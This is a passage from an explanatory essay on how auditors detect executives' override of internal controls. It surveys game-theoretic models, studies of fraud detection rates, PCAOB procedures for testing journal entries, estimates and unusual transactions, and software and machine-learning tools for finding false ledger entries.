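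Later models changed the assumptions and often the results. In *Strategic auditing*, Cheng and Childs (2001) assumed that the client knows whether its reporting system is inherently risky but the auditor does not. They found that a high level of auditing could then be a stable fixed choice. Cook reports that Fellingham, Newman and Patterson gave a numerical example in which the auditor does best by choosing at random between two sample sizes. If that is right, there may be no single best sample size when someone is trying to evade the sample.

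Cook's model has two kinds of manager, one of whom finds fraud easier to commit, and an auditor who must divide limited resources between finding errors and preventing fraud. The model has no equilibrium in which the manager's effort on the controls always reveals which kind of manager the auditor faces. A manager planning a fraud may therefore keep the controls in good order. Cook also shows that steps to reduce the risk of missing errors can increase the risk of missing fraud.

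Smith, Tiras and Vichitlekarn (2000), in *The Interaction between Internal Control Assessment and Substantive Testing in Audits for Fraud*, modelled an auditor who first assesses controls to judge the possibility of fraud and then tests transactions directly. In their model, the probability of undetected fraud stayed the same however the auditor divided resources between the two stages, although assessing controls could save the auditor money.

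These results depend on the strong assumptions that the players are fully rational and know each other's costs, which real auditors can only guess at. Most of the models cover a single audit, although a finance chief may watch the same firm at work for ten years. Some predictions are hard to believe. In the invented game above, doubling the manager's loss from 40 to 80 does not reduce override; the auditor checks less often instead, about 11 percent of the time. Shibano's model, which does separate fraud from error, assumes that the manager cannot override the control system, but Cook objects that any sufficiently large fraud must be able to override it.

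The models therefore cannot be used to estimate how often override happens. They give auditors a good reason to be unpredictable, and the PCAOB tells auditors to vary their control tests from year to year partly to make the tests less predictable.

### Whether strong controls restrain executives anyway

A defender of control testing could accept all this and still argue that strong controls make override harder. A finance chief who could once post an entry alone now needs help from a preparer, an approver and perhaps a systems administrator, any of whom might refuse or report the request. On this view, an auditor who confirms that the controls are strong has evidence that override is harder, even without finding a case of it.

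Colleagues who answer to the same executive do not decide independently whether to report an override, and the executive can choose whom to ask, as WorldCom's managers did when some of their staff refused. The chance that at least one person reports it is therefore probably lower than it would be if they decided independently. In that case, if each person had a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 percent with two people and 40 percent with ten.

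The profession has long been divided over whether strong controls deter fraud by managers. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) quotes an SEC commissioner who thought they deter it significantly, and a forensic accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers who thought they have "little to no effect against collusion". Before the United States required audits of internal control, an expert panel on audit effectiveness declined to recommend control testing because it was not clear that strong controls would reduce fraud by managers.

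Donelson and colleagues then used auditors' opinions on internal control from 2004 to 2007 to identify companies with a material weakness, a deficiency serious enough to create a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. They matched these companies with similar ones without a material weakness and counted the frauds by top managers that came to light between 2005 and 2010. The fraud rate was 2.49 percent for companies with a material weakness and 0.92 percent for the others.

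Donelson and colleagues' result held when they left out frauds where the legal complaint mentioned the disclosure of a control weakness. They excluded these cases because disclosure may simply lead lawyers and regulators to look harder. They also found that a weakness predicted only frauds that were already under way. If weak controls were merely a sign of dishonest management, one would expect a weakness to predict later frauds too. The finding fits better with weak controls giving managers an opportunity, an idea for which they cite Caplan (1999), in *Internal Controls and the Detection of Management Fraud*.

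In the version published in 2017, Donelson and colleagues conclude that the higher risk is associated with weaknesses in entity-wide controls, not with weaknesses in particular processes. An ineffective internal audit department is an entity-wide weakness, while a faulty approval step for journal entries is a process-level weakness, the kind that a sample of 60 entries tests for.

Strong controls may also help by making fraud easier to see. Cook describes a model by Matsumura and Tucker in which the auditor's first test measures the rate of errors in the accounts. When good controls keep clerical errors rare, a fraud is less likely to be mistaken for one.

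The reply is therefore partly right. Evidence that entity-wide controls are strong justifies starting from a lower probability of override, say 4 percent instead of 10, but it does not make the test better at finding an override. If the audit detects 5 percent of overrides, a clean report reduces that 4 percent only to 3.8 percent. The strength of controls is also an imperfect guide to whether accounts are accurate. Cunningham (2025), in testimony to a US congressional committee, noted that a company can have weak controls and clean accounts, or strong controls and misstatements. In the McCombs School of Business' *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud* (2017), Donelson pointed out that the overall risk of fraud remains low even when the rate doubles.

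### Controls over override itself

An audit of internal control under AS 2201 covers more than approvals. Paragraph .14 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the company has controls that address the risk of management overriding its other controls. The PCAOB's examples are controls over unusual transactions (particularly those that lead to late or odd journal entries), year-end adjustments, related-party transactions and significant estimates, and controls that reduce managers' incentives to falsify results. The auditor must also assess whether top management shows integrity and whether the board or audit committee actually oversees financial reporting.

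Suppose the accounting system sends the chair of the audit committee a list of all manual entries above one million dollars after each quarter, and the finance chief cannot edit the list. This is a better defence against the finance chief than a second signature in the accounts department, because the chair does not work for the finance chief. The auditor can test whether the list is complete, who can change the program that produces it, and whether the chair ever asked for the documents behind an entry.

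But the auditor is still testing a control, so some of the same difficulties apply. Minutes of a committee meeting are much better evidence that the members discussed the list than that they asked difficult questions about it. An adjustment made outside the ledger will not be on the list. The PCAOB accepts that there may be no documentary evidence for some of the most important matters, such as management's philosophy and operating style.

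The opinion also applies to a single date, usually the last day of the financial year. If a company replaces a bad control in the autumn and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor does not have to test the old one to give an opinion on internal control. A finance chief could have overridden the old control to make an entry in March, and a clean opinion as of December would not cover that override. The auditor of the financial statements would still have to consider the entry, but could do so only after finding it.

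An auditor can report a material weakness without catching anyone, because its severity depends on whether the controls could let a misstatement through, not on whether one has happened. This is probably the most useful thing an audit of internal control adds, since the auditor can object to a finance chief's unchecked power before the finance chief misuses it. AS 2201 also treats any identified fraud by senior management, even a small one, as an indicator of a material weakness. In practice, the warning often comes late. Donelson and colleagues cite research by Scholz in which disclosures of material weaknesses followed 88 percent of fraudulent restatements. They also cite a study by Rice and Weber in which the vast majority of companies that had to correct their accounts did not report their existing weaknesses until after they announced the correction.

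## How often auditors catch fraud by senior management

Nobody keeps a reliable count of management overrides, so the evidence on how often auditors find them comes mostly from studies of fraud in general. Of the frauds that came to light, external auditors caught between about 2 percent, in the broadest study, and 24 percent, at large American companies after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The 2 percent figure includes a lot of petty theft, and the 24 percent figure is based on very few cases.

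### Fraud of every size

The 2 percent figure comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest report in a series that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, began in 1996. In the summer of 2025, the ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024 in which someone defrauded their own organisation. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. To be included, a case had to be fully investigated, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

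Tips exposed 43 percent of these frauds and internal audit 15 percent. External audit exposed about 2 percent, even though 83 percent of the victim organisations had their financial statements externally audited. More than half of the tips came from employees, and customers and suppliers sent many of the others.

The kind of fraud better explains why external auditors caught so few cases. About 90 percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, while only 6 percent involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000. Roughly two-fifths of the victims had revenue of at least $500 million a year, and auditors of companies that size do not look for losses that small. Organisations told their external auditor about the fraud in only 9 percent of cases, which suggests that most of these frauds had little to do with the audit. The median loss from frauds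 that external auditors found was more than twice that from frauds exposed by tips.

Senior offenders were a minority, but their frauds cost more and lasted longer.

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

A fraud that lasts 23 months continues through at least one year-end and usually two, so the typical executive's fraud at an audited company probably went undetected through at least one annual audit. But some of these frauds would have had little effect on the accounts. Among offenders who worked in executive or upper management, 20 percent had falsified financial statements and 66 percent had engaged in corruption, which includes bribery and conflicts of interest.

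In ACFE's survey, examiners named override as the main control weakness in 19 percent of cases, second to a lack of controls, at 33 percent. But the share was 19 or 20 percent at every rank, including junior employees, who lack the authority to override a control in COSO's sense, so the examiners were presumably also counting employees who evaded controls. Executives committed 16 percent of the frauds in the sample, and override was the main weakness in 20 percent of those, or about 3 percent of all cases. That figure may understate management override, since examiners could choose only one main weakness. In another 20 percent of executives' cases, they chose a poor example set by top management, which could easily accompany an override.

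The survey may also undercount the fraud that auditors catch, because most respondents were in-house investigators and only 2 percent were external auditors. If an auditor questions a false entry and the company quietly reverses it, an in-house investigator may never hear of it.

### Fraud at large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied cases closer to an external auditor's work. The researchers started with 2,171 securities class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a company's shareholders, filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004, and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. To remove frivolous claims, they dropped suits that courts had dismissed and settlements below $3 million. They also excluded cases in which outside agents, not managers, had started the wrongdoing. This left 216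 alleged frauds, including Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth.

For each case they searched press coverage, typically about 800 articles, to find out who first exposed the fraud. They set aside cases that the company itself had revealed, often after a change of management or a financial crisis, and analysed the other 152. Employees exposed 17 percent of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5 percent, and industry regulators and the media 13 percent each. Auditors exposed 10.5 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The auditors' 16 cases were about 7 percent of all 216.

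Deciding who exposed a fraud first takes judgement. Dyck and colleagues credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. They credited short sellers whenever bets against a company had risen unusually high in the three months before the news broke. An earlier draft credited employees with 19 percent of cases and industry regulators with 16 percent, so the shares are probably accurate only to within a few percentage points. The companies settled without a court finding of fraud, and some cases may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

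Auditors' share rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Dyck and colleagues linked the rise to Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99, an American standard of October 2002 that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. But auditors caught only 16 frauds across both periods, so a few cases could account for the change. The higher rate also may not have lasted, because missing a fraud was especially dangerous for auditors in the aftermath of Enron.

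These cases concern managers' fraud, but they do not show how senior the managers were. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, a study COSO published in 2010, covered 347 cases of alleged accounting fraud at US public companies that the SEC pursued from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89 percent of them, up from 83 percent in COSO's previous study, which covered 1987 to 1997. Cullinan and Sutton's smaller sample gave a similar result.

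The SEC chooses which cases to bring, and it may be especially inclined to name the two officers responsible for the accounts. Being named also doesn't prove guilt. Even after a generous allowance for both problems, senior managers would account for most large accounting frauds, whereas owners and executives committed only 16 percent of the frauds in ACFE's survey. Evidence on accounting fraud at large companies is therefore a reasonable substitute for evidence on fraud by senior managers. It is a poorer substitute for evidence on override, because neither study shows whether the executives bypassed good controls or worked at companies that lacked them.

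### What exposing a fraud costs

An auditor who exposes a fraud may lose the client. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who had done so lost the account within about a year, compared with 14 to 15 percent of auditors of fraudulent companies who had not exposed the fraud and 5 percent of auditors of large companies generally. The comparison exaggerates the penalty somewhat, because an auditor's resignation sometimes reveals the fraud. Dyck and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the auditors who exposed fraud gained other clients in return.

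Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different duties. Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to come forward. American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent in all others.

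### Fraud that stays hidden

All these percentages are shares of known frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke that autumn, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and short sellers searched the same companies for similar frauds. Clients of other audit firms faced less scrutiny. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, researchers can estimate how many frauds ordinary scrutiny misses from the additional frauds found among them.

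The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that the same proportion of companies, f, had committed fraud in both groups. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If ordinary scrutiny exposes a proportion d of frauds, the share of companies with a known fraud is f × d in the ordinary group and f × 1 in the Andersen group. Dividing the first by the second leaves d:

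detection rate = share of other companies with a known fraud / share of former Andersen clients with a known fraud

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds began before Andersen collapsed, so the managers who started them could not have been reacting to the extra scrutiny that followed.

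Auditors helped expose 21 of these frauds. The published ratio implies that 7 were at former Andersen clients (1.98 percent of those clients) and 14 at the other companies (0.58 percent). Dividing 0.58 by 1.98 gives a detection rate of 29 percent. The researchers repeated the calculation with three other measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors exposed, directly or indirectly | 21 | 29% |
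| Corrections of published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is that 33 percent of frauds come to light, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It combines only the first two measures because class actions can also result from misconduct such as secret price-fixing, which new auditors were much less likely to uncover than false accounts. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by 0.33, an estimated 10 percent or so were committing one, whether or not it was ever discovered.

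Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse than other auditors' clients, which would have made the estimated detection rate too low. They compared the two groups in 1998 to 2000 on eight measures, including statistical scores that predict manipulation of accounts. They also repeated the main calculation for frauds that came to light in 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. Even if Andersen's clients had been 50 percent more prone to fraud, the detection rate would be 50 percent instead of 33, and half of all frauds would still be hidden.

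The 33 percent estimate, however, assumes that every fraud at these companies came to light. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to a new firm with the account, so some frauds probably stayed hidden. If so, the true detection rate is below 33 percent.

The small number of cases behind the first estimate is a bigger problem. If two of the seven frauds at former Andersen clients had stayed hidden, the estimate would have been 41 percent instead of 29. The second measure uses many more cases, but it counts corrections to the accounts, which are not always evidence of fraud. A new auditor has little reason to defend a predecessor's doubtful judgements, so some of the extra corrections may reflect disagreements about accounting.

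Other estimates vary widely. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Zakolyukina in which only 6 percent of manipulation is discovered, but the model defines manipulation much more broadly. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025), employees and board members reported known fraud losses of just over 1 percent of their company's revenue. Survey participants estimated the typical company's total loss at 2.5 percent. That would mean more than half of the losses are unknown, but the 2.5 percent figure is an opinion and covers fraud of every kind.

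### Warnings about weak controls

An auditor who misses a fraud may still have warned investors that the company's controls might not prevent one. In Rice and Weber's 2012 study, such warnings usually came too late. All the companies in the sample had misstatements that could be traced to weak controls, so in principle each should have reported a material weakness while its accounts were wrong. The proportion that did so fell over the study period and was lower among large companies and clients of large audit firms.

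These results depend on hindsight. Once a company has admitted that its accounts were wrong, it is hard to maintain that its controls were sound, even though the weakness may have been difficult to see beforehand. Many corrections also follow honest mistakes, so the study is more about the reliability of control reports than about override.

Donelson and colleagues counted frauds by top managers, so their figures are more relevant here. The study's fraud rates were about 2.5 percent for companies that reported a material weakness and 0.9 percent for those that did not. If 100 of 1,000 companies reported a weakness, those rates would imply two or three frauds among the 100 and about eight among the other 900. More than three-quarters of the frauds would be at companies that had reported no weakness, and 97 or 98 of the 100 reported weaknesses would not be followed by a known fraud. A reported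 weakness is a reason to look harder at a company, but the absence of one is not much reassurance about its executives.

### Whether "rarely" is fair

The 2009 study credited only whoever exposed a fraud first, which understates what auditors contribute. If an auditor qualified its opinion on a company's accounts, and a stock analyst read the qualification, investigated and published the story, the study would credit the analyst. In later work, Dyck and colleagues went back to the same cases and also credited auditors with frauds that an analyst or the company had revealed after a qualified audit opinion, provided that the qualification could plausibly relate to the fraud. This brought the auditors' total to 44 frauds, about a fifth of the original 216.

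Together, the two studies suggest that auditors expose roughly 2 to 3 percent of all frauds at large companies, if a third of frauds come to light and auditors are the first to expose 7 percent of those. With the wider definition, the figure is about 7 percent. Both figures are close to the 5 percent row in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, where a clean report was almost no evidence about override. The chance that any one audit exposes a fraud would be lower, because a fraud can last through several audits.

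This may be too harsh, because many of the 216 cases were not accounting frauds. About a third of the class actions concerned a failure to tell investors about some other breach of the law. The Andersen comparison gives a rate of 29 percent in normal times for the kinds of fraud that auditors do expose. It is fair to say that auditors rarely expose corporate fraud as a whole, but safer to say that they expose fraud in the accounts less than a third of the time. The rate for override of otherwise good controls is probably lower, since there is no weak control to make the auditor suspicious, but none of these studies measured it.

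Public cases also leave out frauds that auditors catch early. If the auditor in the four-million-dollar example asks for the missing documents in January and the company reverses the entry before publishing its accounts, the auditor has caught an override, but shareholders have no false statement to sue over. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample omits such frauds. Nobody knows how common they are, partly because the finance chief will call the entry a mistake and the auditor may be unable to show otherwise.

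Audits may also deter executives from attempting fraud. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 finance chiefs would falsify their accounts if there were no audits. The prospect of an audit deters 60 of them, and auditors get another 10 to correct their accounts before publication. The remaining 30 publish false accounts, and auditors later expose two of them. The public record would then show auditors catching two of at most 30 frauds, even though audits had kept 70 sets of false accounts from reaching investors.

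Evidence that audits deter fraud is limited. In ACFE's survey, organisations with an external audit of their financial statements had a median fraud loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without one, and their frauds lasted 12 months instead of 15. The differences were larger for surprise audits. Organisations that used them had a median loss of $74,000 and a median duration of 8 months, against $149,000 and 16 months for those that did not. Organisations that carry out surprise audits probably take fraud more seriously in other ways too, so the audits may not account for the whole difference. Still, one would expect this pattern if offenders plan around the checks they can foresee.

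## Audit procedures aimed at override

Because control tests reveal little about override, AS 2401 requires auditors to search directly for signs of it in journal entries, accounting estimates and significant unusual transactions. Auditors must also make some of their work unpredictable, as the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* explains.

### Journal entries

The auditor first checks that the list of journal entries is complete, because no one can select an entry that is missing from it. The auditor also needs to know how entries get into the accounts, including who can start one and what approvals it needs. Suppose a company says that 11 people can post manual entries, but its system gives 14 people permission. The three the company left out are the finance chief, the finance chief's assistant and a systems administrator. They may never have posted an entry, but the auditor would start by reading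 any that they did post.

Some systems also produce a report of entries that they rejected or that fell outside set limits. If the system rejected an entry twice on the last night of the quarter and then accepted it under another user's name, the auditor should ask why.

Next the auditor selects entries to test. The PCAOB lists features that false entries often have. They may involve seldom-used accounts, come from people who do not normally post entries, or appear at the end of the period with little explanation. Their amounts may be round numbers or repeatedly end in the same digits. The auditor should also consider accounts that contain estimates, transfers between group companies, or unreconciled differences.

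The company with the four-million-dollar entry posts 40,000 manual entries a year, four of them false. The table shows five entries from around its year-end, of which B and E are false.

| Entry | Date posted | Posted by | Amount | Description | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 December | Payroll clerk | $1,284,310 | December payroll | None |
| B | 31 December, 11.40 p.m. | Accountant who posts daily | $4,000,000 | "Q4 adjustment" | Late, round, unexplained |
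| C | 31 December | Tax manager who posts twice a year | $2,315,872 | Tax for the year, calculation attached | Late, unusual poster |
| D | 4 January, after closing | Accountant who posts daily | $650,000 | Reversal of a duplicate invoice | Late, round |
| E | 14 November | Accountant who posts daily | $3,912,640 | Freight costs added to equipment | None |

An auditor who tests every entry with at least two warning signs will select B, C and D. The tax calculation supports C, and for D the auditor finds the same invoice recorded twice. Nothing supports B, and the accountant says the finance chief asked for it. The auditor never looks at E, because the finance chief chose a quiet day in the middle of the quarter, an uneven amount and a believable description. The PCAOB says that testing should ordinarily focus on the end of the period, but that auditors should also consider whether to test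 entries from the rest of the year.

Suppose these rules select 300 of the year's 40,000 entries, including three of the four false ones. An auditor who tests all 300 will examine those three. An auditor who tests a random 60 of the 300 has about a 49 percent chance of examining at least one, compared with 0.6 percent for a random 60 from the whole ledger. The auditor who samples the 300 will still miss all three false entries about half the time, even though the rules selected them.

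The auditor then has to examine the support for each selected entry. The best evidence comes from outside the finance department, such as a bank statement or a delivery note signed by the customer. If the finance chief produces a contract to support one of these entries, the auditor can ask the sales department for its own copy. AS 2401 also requires auditors to ask people involved in financial reporting about inappropriate or unusual activity in processing entries.

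These tests would probably have exposed WorldCom's enormous, unsupported entries if Arthur Andersen had been able to see the ledger. The managers' refusal to grant access was reason enough for Andersen to go to the audit committee.

Override at HealthSouth would have been harder to detect, because rules based on size or round numbers would have missed many of the small, varied entries that its staff allegedly made. A search for repeated descriptions such as "AP Summary" might have worked better.

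### What inspectors find

Auditors often test journal entries badly. In January 2025, PCAOB staff wrote that they were still finding a large number of deficiencies in this testing. Some auditors of smaller public companies tested none of the entries that met their own fraud criteria. Others tested only some of them and had no good reason for leaving out the rest. Some could not show why they had chosen their criteria, including how they had considered manual and automated entries. The staff warned that override can involve automated entries as well as manual ones. For example, an executive could have someone change the formula behind an entry that the system posts every month.

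The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* cites examples from inspections in which auditors only asked questions when the fraud risk called for direct tests. Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB's staff gave a rate for these failures, so it is hard to say how many audits they affect.

The PCAOB's staff described good practices at audit firms. Some firms make audit teams consult a colleague if they do not test every entry that the firm's software picks out. Others bring in computer specialists to help check that the list of entries is complete. Both practices seem sensible, but testing every entry the software picks out is only practical if it picks out reasonably few.

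### How well software finds false entries

Simple rules for selecting entries tend to produce long lists. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, built an artificial ledger of 51,076 entries and planted 573 anomalies in it. One of their rules listed the 1,000 largest postings, among which they had planted 20 anomalies, so an auditor would have to read about 50 entries for each one.

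Auditors can also use machine learning. A program learns what is normal in a ledger and ranks every entry by how unusual it is, so that the auditor can start with the most unusual. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, tested nine such programs on the ledgers of four real companies. They altered 1.5 percent of the records in five ways, for example by making an amount extreme or using an account the company had never used. They also tested the programs on a public artificial ledger with eight kinds of anomaly. The table shows how many anomalies the best program for each ledger ranked in its top 100 entries.

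| Ledger | Records | Anomalies | Anomalies in the top 100 | Expected in a random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company C | 3,461 | 52 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Company A | 5,080 | 76 | 29 | 1.5 |
| Company B | 17,505 | 263 | 42 | 1.5 |
| Company D | 279,975 | 4,200 | 98 | 1.5 |
| Public artificial ledger | 102,429 | 850 | 40 | 0.8 |

Of the 98 out of 100 at Company D, on average about 96 were of one kind, postings to a never-used account. An auditor who read that list would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds. Every program did poorly at finding entries in which the account on the other side had been changed to one that the company had never used. The best result for these was 15 percent found at the smallest company and 1 percent at the largest.

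Rare entries are also often legitimate. On the artificial ledger, five of the nine programs each filled at least 96 of their top 100 places with legitimate entries that involved rarely used accounts.

The artificial ledger also contained 20 entries that supposedly settled an earlier transaction but referred to an unrelated one. The program that found the most anomalies in its top 1,000 ranked none of these 20 higher than number 4,641. Even a program trained on labelled examples put none of them in its top 1,000. Gronewald and colleagues then tried a simple check, comparing each settling entry with the transaction it referred to, and all 20 appeared in the top 1,000. For these entries, checking whether two records matched as they should was more useful than a general measure of oddness.

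The researchers also simulated an auditor who reviewed 25 entries at a time and told the program which were anomalies. On the artificial ledger, this raised the average number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40 to 68. The average number of kinds of anomaly found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight, because the program mostly learned to find more of the kinds it had already found.

These results probably overstate how well the programs would find an override. Nobody had tried to hide the planted anomalies, and they were 150 times as common at the four companies as four false entries in 40,000 would be. The programs might all fail to flag entry E in the example as unusual if the company often moves freight costs to equipment.

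Language models may help with entries of that sort, because they can assess whether a description makes sense. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) found that models such as LLaMA and Gemma did better than rule-based tests and older machine-learning methods on both artificial and real ledgers. The models also explained why an entry looked wrong. If a description is plausible but false, however, the auditor still needs evidence from outside the ledger.

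### Estimates

An executive can sometimes raise reported profit without making a false entry. Accounts contain many estimates, such as how much customers will fail to pay, and a finance chief can tell staff to assume that fewer will default. The resulting entry goes through the normal process with a calculation attached.

AS 2401 therefore requires a retrospective review, in which the auditor selects estimates from last year that carry a fraud risk and compares them with what happened. The five estimates below are made-up examples from one company's accounts.

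| Estimate | Last year's figure | Actual outcome | Effect of the error on last year's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts that customers will not pay | $3.0 million | $3.8 million | $0.8 million too high |
| Cost of warranty repairs | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million too high |
| Refunds for returned goods | $1.5 million | $1.9 million | $0.4 million too high |
| Cost of settling legal claims | $4.0 million | $4.6 million | $0.6 million too high |
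| Sale value of old stock | $6.0 million | $5.3 million | $0.7 million too high |

An auditor who looked at any one of these errors might accept it as an honest misjudgement. But all five raised profit, by $3 million in total. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five raising profit would be 1 in 32.

That pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it. Among 1,000 honest companies with five such estimates, about 31 would show the same pattern by chance. The errors may also share a cause, since a recession can both leave customers unable to pay and reduce the value of old stock. The auditor should look next at this year's estimates. If the company still assumes that $3 million of debts will go unpaid after losing $3.8 million last year, it needs a good explanation. The auditor can also make an independent estimate or bring in a specialist.

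A company may also understate its profit in a good year by setting aside too much for future costs, then release the excess in a bad year. An auditor should therefore also be suspicious if every error lowered profit. By comparing WorldCom's accruals with the bills that later arrived, its auditor could have seen that the company had released too much.

The review's main weakness is that it comes late. By the time the auditor learns that last year's estimates were too favourable, investors have had last year's accounts for months. Some outcomes, such as the cost of a long lawsuit, are not known for many years. An executive may also be able to delay the bad news, for example by giving another year's credit to a customer who will never pay.

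### Significant unusual transactions

An executive can also create a real transaction whose only purpose is to change the accounts. Unlike many false entries, it involves a contract and another party, so the auditor has more to check.

Suppose a company is $4 million short of its target. On 29 December it sells $4 million of software licences to Alder, a company set up in October. In January it buys $4.1 million of "consulting services" from Alder. The sale gets the company to its target, and the January purchase returns Alder's money plus $100,000.

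The auditor might learn of the sale by reading board minutes, testing journal entries or asking staff. Paragraph .66A of AS 2401 then requires the auditor to read the documents and check whether they match the purpose managers gave for the sale. The auditor must also check whether the company approved the sale under its own policies and, if Alder still owes money, whether Alder can pay.

Paragraph .67 lists signs that a transaction may be fraudulent, and the Alder sale has several. The sale allows the company to reach a financial target, the two companies effectively reverse it soon after year-end, and Alder may not be able to pay without the company's help. Other signs include an overly complex structure and a previously undisclosed connection between the parties. The auditor should also consider whether managers seem more interested in the accounting treatment than in the deal itself, and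 whether they discussed it with the board or its audit committee.

Approval is the weakest of these checks, because the finance chief may have approved the sale or told someone else to. Evidence from Alder is better, especially if the auditor chooses whom to contact there, because a contact the finance chief named may reply falsely to a written request. The auditor can also ask Alder directly whether there is any agreement outside the contract.

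The procedure applies only to transactions that the auditor has identified as unusual. A deal that managers repeat every quarter may look routine, and managers can split a large deal into smaller ones that attract no attention. The procedure would also have done little to detect WorldCom's largest false entries, which involved no other party.

### Surprise and interviews

The procedures described so far work less well if executives know exactly what the auditor will do. Auditors can vary their work by visiting a different warehouse, counting cash without warning or testing items below the usual size limit. If they suspect that stock has been falsified, the PCAOB suggests that they open boxes and check whether stacks of goods are hollow. They can phone customers as well as write to them.

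Suppose half of HealthSouth's facilities each had a fictitious asset too small for the company's auditors to question. If the auditors had chosen five facilities at random and asked to see every new asset at each, there would have been about a 97 percent chance that at least one of the five had a fictitious asset. Surprise visits would have worked well because the fraud was spread so widely. They would do much less to catch a single false entry at head office, and announcing a visit a week ahead gives staff time to prepare.

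Interviews can reveal overrides that leave no unusual record. The PCAOB suggests talking to people who work in areas where the auditor has identified a fraud risk. These people don't have to be senior. The accountant who posted entry E may know that the freight costs were unrelated to equipment. An auditor could ask the accountant whether anyone has ever told them to post an entry without supporting documentation.

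How people answer an auditor's questions depends partly on who else is in the room. People who fear for their jobs may say nothing, as many did at WorldCom and HealthSouth, and those who took part have reasons to lie. Auditors also find it hard to ask good questions about a problem they do not suspect. If two people give different accounts, the revised international standard requires the auditor to investigate.

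### Whether auditors adapt to a clever opponent

Auditors who suspect fraud do not necessarily change their work in useful ways. *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment in which auditors who were told that a client had a material weakness made more changes to their plans than those who were not. Most of the changes were larger samples, which were no better at uncovering fraud. In the example of four false entries in 40,000, doubling a random sample from 60 to 120 raises the chance of drawing one of them from 0.6 to 1.2 percent. The auditors in the experiment worked alone, but in practice auditors work in teams, so a colleague might have suggested something better.

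Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, tested two possible remedies, strategic reasoning (thinking about how managers would respond to the audit) and group brainstorming. Practising auditors planned an audit for a particular fraud case, and the researchers compared their plans with the changes to a standard plan that a panel of fraud experts thought would be effective. Each method led to more effective changes, but using both was not significantly better than using one. The experiment measured only the quality of the plans, so the better plans might still have caught few additional frauds.

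In a laboratory game described in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011), some participants played auditors, who divided their resources among several accounts, and others played managers, who could override the controls on those accounts. When not prompted, the auditors concentrated on accounts that looked risky for reasons unrelated to the managers' strategy. The managers responded by overriding controls more often on the accounts that appeared low-risk.

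Bowlin then asked some of the auditors to predict what managers would expect and how they would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. An earlier version of the work, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, found that prompted auditors used more resources overall and devoted almost all of the increase to low-risk accounts. The game was far simpler than an audit, but the results are a reason for caution about concentrating work where risk seems highest.

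Auditing standards require each audit team to discuss how fraud might happen. *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud*, a survey of auditors about 179 audits, found that the quality of these discussions varied considerably. Joe Brazel, a co-author, told NC State (2010) that teams with high-quality brainstorming used techniques such as surprise inventory checks. Because this was a survey, good brainstorming may not have caused the better work, as teams that take fraud seriously probably do both.

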